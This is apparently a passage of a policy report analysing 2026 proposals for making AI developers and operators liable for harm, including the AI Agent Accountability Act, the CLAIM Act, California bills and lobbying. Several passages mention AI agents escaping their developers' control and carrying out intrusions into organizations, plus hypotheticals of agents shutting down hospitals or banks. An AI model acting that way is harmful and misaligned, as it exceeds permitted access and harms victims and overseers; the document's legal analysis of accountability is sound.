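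Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that the first company whose agent escaped its control could claim ignorance, but that after several incidents every developer knows what its products can do. This is a strong argument for calling a later incident reckless. It is weaker as proof of intentional access, because a company can know that some agent may eventually break into something without knowing that this one is now breaking into a bank. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not bring such a charge under the current statute.

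President Trump signed an order on June 2 telling the attorney general to give priority to hacking cases that involve AI. Cohen and colleagues think the order increases the legal risk for companies that test agents with reduced safeguards. The order can't change what prosecutors have to prove in those cases.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, responded on October 1 by announcing the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the hacking law to cover the people behind an agent. The terms below come from a Taiwanese press report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

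An operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer that knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place against it. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against both, including for conspiracy and attempts. Murphy said that executives could go to prison, and in the headline of his press release, which Targeted News Service carried, he told developers to put safety first "or Face Prison Time".

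The rule for operators is a recklessness standard. Hawley had described the rule for developers as covering reckless design, but "reasonable safeguards" and "should have known" are the language of negligence. A developer is reckless if it sees a serious danger and ignores it, and negligent if it should have seen the danger. Under the announced terms, a developer whose staff honestly believed that a test network was sealed could be guilty if a careful company would have checked.

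Crimes of negligence are rare in federal law, but they exist. For example, a company manager can go to prison for up to a year for negligently polluting a river. Juries may still hesitate to convict an engineer for a mistake, so prosecutors might reserve such charges for the worst cases.

One advantage of prison over damages is that bankruptcy offers no escape from it. A chief executive has as much to fear from prison at a poor company as at a rich one, so the threat could make managers more careful about harms their company could never pay for. However, the threat would not grow in proportion to the harm.

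The requirement that the developer knew or should have known about the agent's abilities would probably be easy to meet, because frontier developers routinely test how well their models can hack. Most cases would depend on which safeguards were reasonable. That would be hardest to judge for models with public weights, because users can remove the safeguards. The jury might have to decide whether publishing a model that hacks well was itself unreasonable.

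The bill is also limited to hacking. It would not apply to a developer whose model helped someone make a pathogen, and it would not help the family of a teenager who died after talking to a chatbot.

Victims could presumably sue under the hacking law's existing right to recover losses. If so, the bill would give Hugging Face a claim close to the negligence claim it already has under state law, with the important difference that prosecutors could also bring cases.

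### The hearing of September 30

Hawley had presented the bill's main idea the day before the announcement, at a hearing of the homeland security subcommittee he chairs. He said that an AI agent is a product, and that if a company makes it recklessly and it crashes an emergency room or shuts down a bank, the people who made it should be responsible. He had invited Altman, who declined, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday.

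The liability bill had a sponsor from each party, but the parties wanted different things. Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the panel were more concerned with staying ahead of China. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst made that case, while Ashley Moody asked about fraud, harm to children and incident reporting. Democrats mostly wanted mandatory safety standards, and Blumenthal urged support for another Hawley bill, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems.

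On September 29, the White House had offered a third option when Trump hosted AI executives, who signed a commitment to layers of controls and audits that he called "morally binding". A moral commitment gives an injured person no legal basis to sue. It could still have some legal effect, because a company that publicly promises audits and skips them might be deceiving its customers. Ohm named the Federal Trade Commission's power over deceptive practices as one existing way to hold AI companies accountable.

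Ohm also praised state tort law as flexible enough for new situations, but he encouraged Congress to go beyond it. He would let people sue developers and deployers under the hacking law when an AI agent commits a cyberattack. He would also make developers and deployers strictly liable for death or serious physical injury connected to an AI-related cyber incident (LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

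Under Ohm's proposal, if an agent shut down a hospital's computers and a patient on a ventilator died, the family would not have to show which safeguard was missing. If the same agent cost a bank $50 million, the bank would have to rely on the hacking law or on negligence. The proposal is much narrower than Weil's, and it is easier to defend to a skeptical senator because juries are used to putting a value on a death.

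Ohm told the senators that the law does not require AI companies to report when someone hacks or exploits their frontier models. No liability rule can close this gap by itself, because a victim can't sue over an intrusion it never noticed. According to Cohen and colleagues, two of the three organizations in Anthropic's July disclosure had not detected the activity themselves. If Anthropic had kept quiet, it could have expected to pay for only one of the three intrusions, even under strict liability.

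### Trahan's CLAIM Act and Cantwell's framework

A week after the hearing, Trahan released her own draft, the CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This is strict liability, and the people harmed would collect the damages. Of the federal proposals, the CLAIM Act is the closest to the first Rhode Island bill, which also protected people who had never used the system that injured them.

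Strict liability differs in practice from Hawley and Murphy's bill when nobody yet knows what a careful developer would do. A strictly liable developer would pay for a better-isolated test network if it prevented more harm than it cost, while a negligence rule gives the developer no financial reason to buy one if a jury would accept the old network. Under Hawley and Murphy's bill, though, some executives would buy the new network anyway to avoid the risk of prison if a jury found their precautions unreasonable.

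Stanciuc quotes Weil's warning that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "And yet no one could be liable under current law". This is too broad, since a careless developer would be liable for negligence. It is accurate when the developer was careful, and Trahan's draft would change the law for that case.

Trahan proposed strict liability four months after proposing to preempt state laws on AI development. The two drafts could work together because the first would set pre-release safety rules and the second would make developers pay for harm that occurred despite them. This combination resembles the treatment of aircraft and drugs that Marcus and Kornbluh recommend, and it would settle whether victims have a claim once federal law preempts state law. But Congress could pass either draft without the other.

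Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework on the same day as Trahan's draft. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as a comprehensive plan for "catastrophic" risks and mentions lawsuits for damages only in connection with Trahan. Judging by that description, Cantwell's framework is not a negligence, recklessness or strict liability proposal.

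### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic was meanwhile lobbying for a bill based on a framework it had promoted since June. An independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess a developer and its models. The government could block a release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

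These regulatory terms would not change who pays after an accident. The company's emphasis has shifted since 2024, when it told California lawmakers that liability for catastrophes should depend partly on the quality of a developer's safety plan. Power to stop a release does more than liability to address a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. A $200 million break-in falls well below the threshold, and under the reported terms its victims would still have to rely on existing law.

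### Where the bills stood in December 2026

By early December none of these proposals had become law. The differences among them are easier to see side by side.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | To whom | Standard | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Developers, and deployers that alter or misuse a system | Injured people, for damages; the US attorney general, for penalties | Negligence, plus strict liability for defective products | Introduced in September 2025 |
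| Trump America AI Act (Blackburn) | Developers and deployers | Not settled in published summaries | Negligence | Discussion draft |
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Large frontier developers | Federal and state officials, for up to $1 million a day | Breach of a safety rule | Discussion draft |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Operators and developers of agents that hack | Prosecutors, and probably victims | Recklessness for operators, negligence for developers | Announced on October 1 |
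| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers | Third parties, for damages | Strict liability | Draft |

Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that Senators Hawley and Murphy had formally introduced their bill, while LaCasse described it as a plan.

Congress had moved faster on narrower subjects. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list dated August 3, includes one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them. In January the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue people who knowingly make or distribute the images. So senators were willing to create a new right to sue over AI, at least when the defendant was an individual who had acted on purpose.

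Bills that have not passed will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, which should help Trahan and Murphy and puts Cantwell in line to lead the Commerce Committee. Hawley will lose his chairmanship. Durbin did not run for re-election, so the AI LEAD Act will need a new Democratic sponsor in the Senate.

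## Why little of this became law

By December 2026 no legislature had enacted either Weil's or Trout's proposal in full, but smaller pieces had become law. California's 2025 statute on companion chatbots lets an injured person sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk* mentions other 2025 laws that gave people new rights to sue over AI.

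| Part of the proposals | Furthest stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Right to sue under an AI statute | Law, for particular harms |
| Strict liability for defective software, including AI | EU directive, for products that reach the market after December 9 |
| Strict liability for frontier developers | State bills and a draft in Congress |
| Compulsory insurance | Request by the European Parliament in 2020 |
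| Cap on liability with state cover | Proposals by scholars and think tanks |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Proposals by scholars |

Most bills fail whatever they contain, which partly explains why little of this became law. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) counted 1,071 AI bills in the states that year, and POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) cites a count of at least 99 in the current Congress. Only a handful would have made the developers of large models strictly liable, so those could have failed by chance. But chance doesn't explain why the proposals in the last two rows never reached a vote.

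### Who asked for liability

The record is consistent with the idea that liability lacked backers. The groups most worried about catastrophe put their effort into something else, and bills with an organized group behind them advanced further.

A safety group was among the sponsors of SB 1047, but the bill used liability mainly to enforce safety plans. When Senator Scott Wiener announced the expanded SB 53 in July 2025, he ended one message with "No liability", according to MultiState. His office also stressed that the bill imposed no new liability for harm caused by AI. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended the bill's disclosure rules to the San Francisco Public Press as "evidence-generating policy", saying that "we don't really know what the harms are going to be".

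Weil and Woodside start from the same ignorance, but Weil would first make developers pay for harm, while Woodside would first make them publish what they know. The two policies are compatible, and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* points out that published safety policies could help a jury decide what reasonable care means. But campaign groups with only a few lobbyists have to choose what to ask for first, and most chose disclosure and testing.

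The Future of Life Institute published its model strict liability bill in July 2026, more than two years after Weil's main article. In Rhode Island, the supporters who testified included Weil and a member of a local privacy group. New Jersey's chatbot bill had much stronger backing. According to Giella, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay wrote the model for it. The bill got through a committee within two weeks.

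Chatbot bills also have victims' families to speak for them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assembly member who wrote a 2025 bill on children's use of AI, has worked closely with families whose teenagers died by suicide after using AI. Bills on catastrophic risk have no such families behind them, because the deaths they aim to prevent, such as those in a future blackout, have not happened.

Trial lawyers and insurers had little reason to push for a catastrophe liability bill. California's trial lawyers fought the legal shield in SB 813, which threatened claims their clients already had, but a liability rule for catastrophes would have brought them little work until a catastrophe happened. Most insurers were excluding AI from their policies, and a law requiring developers to buy insurance would have pressed insurers to sell coverage they were trying to avoid.

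The safety movement's campaign money also came partly from a developer. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. Anthropic's federal proposals have moved from liability towards testing. That shift did not help the case for liability, though it doesn't show that the donation changed anyone's priorities.

A shortage of sponsors best explains the absence of bills on insurance and near misses. That shortage partly reflects the bills' poor prospects, because legislators avoid sponsoring bills they expect to lose. Weil told Filan in 2024 that many of the state legislators he was advising were afraid to oppose the technology lobby, or at least wanted to neutralize it first.

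### Whether lawmakers doubted the merits

Scholars have serious objections to having courts put a price on a catastrophe. Those objections hardly appear in veto messages, committee reports or floor debates, which suggests that they did not stop the bills.

In his veto message for SB 1047, Newsom objected to the bill's size threshold and did not mention damages. His expert working group then wrote a report that, according to Transformer, contained no serious discussion of liability, though Weil and Arnold had asked for one. These omissions were not rejections of liability. The staff of California's Senate Judiciary Committee came closest to discussing the theory, relying on it to object to the liability shield in SB 813.

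No bill contained Weil's formula, so legislators also had no occasion to object to it. SB 1047 tied its penalties to the cost of computing power, and Rhode Island's bills covered injuries that had actually happened. TechNet raised the difficulty of proving causation. But the same difficulty led the European Commission to propose its liability directive, so it can also be a reason to legislate.

In early 2024, Weil wrote in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that most people who objected to his proposals doubted the catastrophic risk or the political feasibility, rather than the merits. That reading favors his proposals, and Trout has since argued against punitive damages for near misses while accepting the risk.

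Lawmakers worried that liability would drive away a valuable industry. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* lists a possible chilling effect among the difficulties facing state legislatures. A California watchdog commission had estimated that AI could add more than $400 billion to the state's economy by 2030. In the final debates on SB 53, Diane Dixon, a Republican legislator, asked Wiener how anyone could know that the bill would not stifle innovation. He answered that it was "very light touch", and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it in almost the same words.

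This doubt concerns the merits, but it applies to any costly rule. It helps explain why legislators preferred small penalties, but it is little evidence of whether they thought a jury could put a dollar value on a $10 trillion disaster. The pricing problem probably mattered earlier, because it made the near-miss formula hard to turn into a bill.

### Leaving it to judges

Courts made most American tort law, so a legislator might reasonably leave AI liability to them. The best precedent is strict liability for defective products. In 1944, in a case about an exploding bottle, Traynor was the only justice on the California Supreme Court to argue for it. In 1963, after a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and hit William Greenman in the forehead, Traynor wrote the opinion that made it California law without a vote of the legislature. Courts in most other states followed.

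Legislatures tend to make it harder to sue. When Filan asked how often statutes make it easier, Weil answered that such statutes "almost never happen". Tort reform usually limits claims, often because doctors or businesses complain about the price of insurance. Weil thinks judges are more evenly balanced between claimants and defendants, and he was mildly optimistic that they would accept strict liability for frontier AI.

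In February 2026, Allison Merilees, who had just retired as chief counsel to the California Assembly's Judiciary Committee, told a conference in Sacramento that courts might do more than lawmakers to hold technology companies accountable. She gave the example of Amazon, which had lobbied successfully against bills to make it responsible for goods that other merchants sold through its site. Judges held it strictly liable for some of those goods anyway, as Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) reports. One was a replacement laptop battery that caught fire.

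Courts have begun to handle liability claims over AI. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honor a discount that its chatbot had wrongly promised, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. National Law Review describes an American complaint that seeks to hold the maker of an AI tool strictly liable for the tool's design, manufacture and lack of warnings, but does not name the users who typed the prompts as defendants.

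Yet few sitting legislators have said that they held back for this reason. The people who have given it, such as Bessent and Sacks, work in or around the executive branch. Several legislators have instead tried to settle by statute whether a chatbot is a product, a question judges were already deciding. Trust in the courts may explain some of the lack of strict liability statutes, but not the lack of insurance bills, because judges can't require a company to buy insurance.

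### What the industry's money bought

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold 2026). Google spent more than $3 million on lobbying in Sacramento in 2025, and Meta spent nearly $5 million.

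These totals also cover chips, data centers, copyright and many other issues. Nobody publishes how much was spent fighting liability, so the fate of the bills is a better test of whether the industry's opposition to it was decisive. If it was, bills that imposed less liability should have done better.

| Measure | Effect on liability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | State could sue for damages and large penalties | Passed, then vetoed |
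| California SB 53 (2025) | No new liability for harm | Law |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Penalties for breaking safety rules, later reduced | Law |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Penalties for breaking safety rules | Law |
| Rhode Island H 5224 and H 8052 | Strict liability | Failed |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Shield for the worst harms | Stalled |
| California SB 813 (2025–26) | Shield for certified models, later dropped | Law without the shield |

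The upper rows fit the prediction, but SB 53 also dropped several requirements unrelated to liability, and any of those changes could have won Newsom's signature. The vote counts show that legislators did not need liability removed to pass a bill. The California Senate passed SB 1047 by 30 to 9 and SB 53 by 29 to 8. The Assembly gave SB 1047 less support, passing it by 48 to 16 compared with 57 to 7 for SB 53, but SB 1047 failed because Newsom vetoed it.

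Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after 165 companies and organizations registered opposition to it, by the San Francisco Public Press's count. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said of Newsom a year later, "He needs money from the tech industry." Steyer was guessing at a motive, and Newsom gave other reasons. Still, the largest developers opposed the bill he vetoed, and the one he signed required much less of them.

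Bauer-Kahan's bill on children's chatbots followed the same pattern. The legislature passed it in 2025, but Newsom vetoed it, saying it could amount to a total ban on AI use by minors. Bauer-Kahan said that social media companies spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session, and she wrongly claimed that this kept the bill from reaching the governor.

Dropping liability from SB 53 didn't end the industry's opposition. Transformer found that companies that had attacked SB 1047 over liability objected to SB 53 over paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws. "Some of these folks are just never going to be happy," said Nathan Calvin, who had moved from one of SB 1047's sponsors to Encode, another advocacy group. Rhode Island is a small state, and its bills failed after a few letters and some testimony against them, without anyone spending millions.

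The lower rows of the table are the hardest to explain by lobbying. If the industry were dominant, it would have won its liability shields as well as defeating strict liability. But neither shield became law, and the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state AI laws. The industry seems much better at blocking new rules than at removing existing ones.

Little of this became law even though polls found majority support for holding AI companies liable for harm. In September 2025 the Bullfinch Group surveyed 1,700 registered voters for the campaign group Demand Progress. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports that 62% thought people harmed by faulty AI recommendations should be able to hold developers or deployers liable, 20% thought Congress should protect the companies, and 18% were unsure. The AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies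 Should be Liable for Harm* reports 73% support for holding the companies liable in an older survey.

Neither result shows that voters want strict liability. Demand Progress's question was hardly neutral, since it contrasted a person misled by a faulty system with a company excused for helping someone build a biological weapon. Someone who picked the first answer could be happy with current negligence law. The poll suggests that liability shields are unpopular, and the shields failed, but it is not evidence that voters would reward legislators for a stricter rule.

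Election spending has been less one-sided than the lobbying. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies and their leaders gave to political groups before the midterms, including money from Anthropic, which wanted more regulation. By late June, according to Fortune (2026), safety groups had spent nearly $28 million on 35 elections and groups opposed to strict rules had spent $22 million, but neither side had achieved much. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found the safety groups far behind in fundraising. After the vote, Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the safety groups well.

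Industry resistance should also grow with the strength of the rule, and a rule strong enough to change a developer's behavior gives the developer a strong reason to fight it. The developer in the earlier example would expect to pay $100 million for its catastrophic risk under strict liability alone and $10 billion under Weil's formula. It could justify spending up to the corresponding amount to block either rule. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have together spent $37 million on federal lobbying since the start of 2024, much less than either amount.

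### Waiting for an accident

Congress had argued about oil-spill liability since the 1970s, partly over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. That dispute is also an obstacle to a federal AI law. On March 24, 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Within 17 months, both houses had passed the final text of the Oil Pollution Act without a dissenting vote, and President George H. W. Bush had signed it.

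The Act contains much of what Trout and others propose for AI. The owner or operator of a ship that spills oil must pay for cleanup and damage even if they were careful, with a few exceptions such as acts of war. Owners or operators of most large ships must prove in advance that they can pay up to a legal limit. A tax on oil, originally five cents a barrel, supplied a fund that could pay up to $1 billion for a spill when the owner ran out of money or refused to pay. The law also required new tankers to have double hulls and let states impose stricter liability.

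The limit on a shipowner's liability for an oil spill was low. For a large tanker it was $1,200 per gross ton, so a ship the size of the *Exxon Valdez*, at about 95,000 gross tons, would have had a limit of about $114 million. Exxon spent more than $2 billion on the cleanup. But the limit doesn't apply if the spill results from gross negligence or from breaking a federal safety rule. An AI law that capped liability could copy that clause, which would give developers a strong reason to follow the regulations.

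The insurance requirement nearly failed. The clubs through which shipowners insure each other refused to issue the guarantees, partly because the Act let claimants sue the guarantor directly. New specialist insurers formed to sell the guarantees before the deadline at the end of 1994. This somewhat supports Trout's hope that developers could set up their own insurer if existing ones declined. Spills from tankers in American waters fell sharply after 1990, but the double hulls and the liability rules arrived together, so their effects are difficult to separate.

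Congress passed the Act after a disaster and without a dissenting vote on the final text, but its liability rules did not charge for near misses, such as a tanker hitting a reef without spilling anything. Punitive damages did not fill the gap. A jury awarded $5 billion against Exxon, and in 2008 the Supreme Court cut the award to about $500 million.

Congress did not strengthen the law after a later, larger accident. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing a much bigger spill. The Act limited damages for an offshore facility to $75 million on top of cleanup costs. BP promised not to rely on the limit and eventually paid more than $60 billion. The House voted to abolish the limit, but the Senate did not act, partly because smaller drilling companies said they could not get insurance without it. AI startups make much the same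 argument.

Legislatures also pass liability laws without an accident, but these tend to be laws that companies want. Nuclear suppliers got their liability cap in 1957, before any reactor had harmed the public. In 1988, before any commercial launch had hurt a bystander, Congress required rocket companies to carry up to $500 million of insurance against injuring the public and offered to seek government money for the next $1.5 billion of claims. The companies wanted the protection because they could not have covered the claims from a large disaster themselves. Europe's revised Product Liability Directive is an exception, since software companies had not asked for it, but it extended a general rule in force since 1985.

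AI bills have followed accidents fairly closely. Deaths involving chatbots came first, and the new rights to sue mostly concern chatbots. In 2024 Representative Ro Khanna asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. In September 2026, after the labs had disclosed their models' intrusions, he published a plan that included liability and criminal penalties for AI companies, according to Semafor. During the SB 53 debate, Wiener had warned that if legislators did nothing and "something goes badly awry", the reaction could be much harsher than his bill.

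Comparing 2024 with the fall of 2026 is the best way to separate the explanations. By then, the industry was spending far more on lobbying, scholars had become better at explaining the problems with near-miss damages, and courts were hearing more cases. All of that should have made liability statutes less likely, but Hawley, Murphy and Trahan proposed new ones within a week of each other. The main change in their favor was that companies had admitted to real incidents. Sponsors came forward because of those incidents, so the earlier shortage of sponsors was at least partly due to a lack of accidents.

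None of those proposals has passed. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, had already said there was only a remote chance of passing AI safety legislation before the November election. But if Congress took as long as it did after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, it would pass a law responding to the July 2026 intrusions in December 2027. The intrusions were also much less visible than an oil slick, and they killed no one.

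Weil told Filan in 2024 that he wanted the proposal worked out in detail before politicians were willing to act. He thought that making companies pay for harm would look moderate once politicians were considering a ban, and by September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a ban on superintelligence. The oil law supports Weil's strategy, since Congress had years of drafts to work from. But it also suggests that Congress would choose a draft about the kind of harm that had just occurred. Congress responded to the *Exxon Valdez* spill with a law about oil, and Hawley and Murphy have responded to the intrusions with a bill about hacking.
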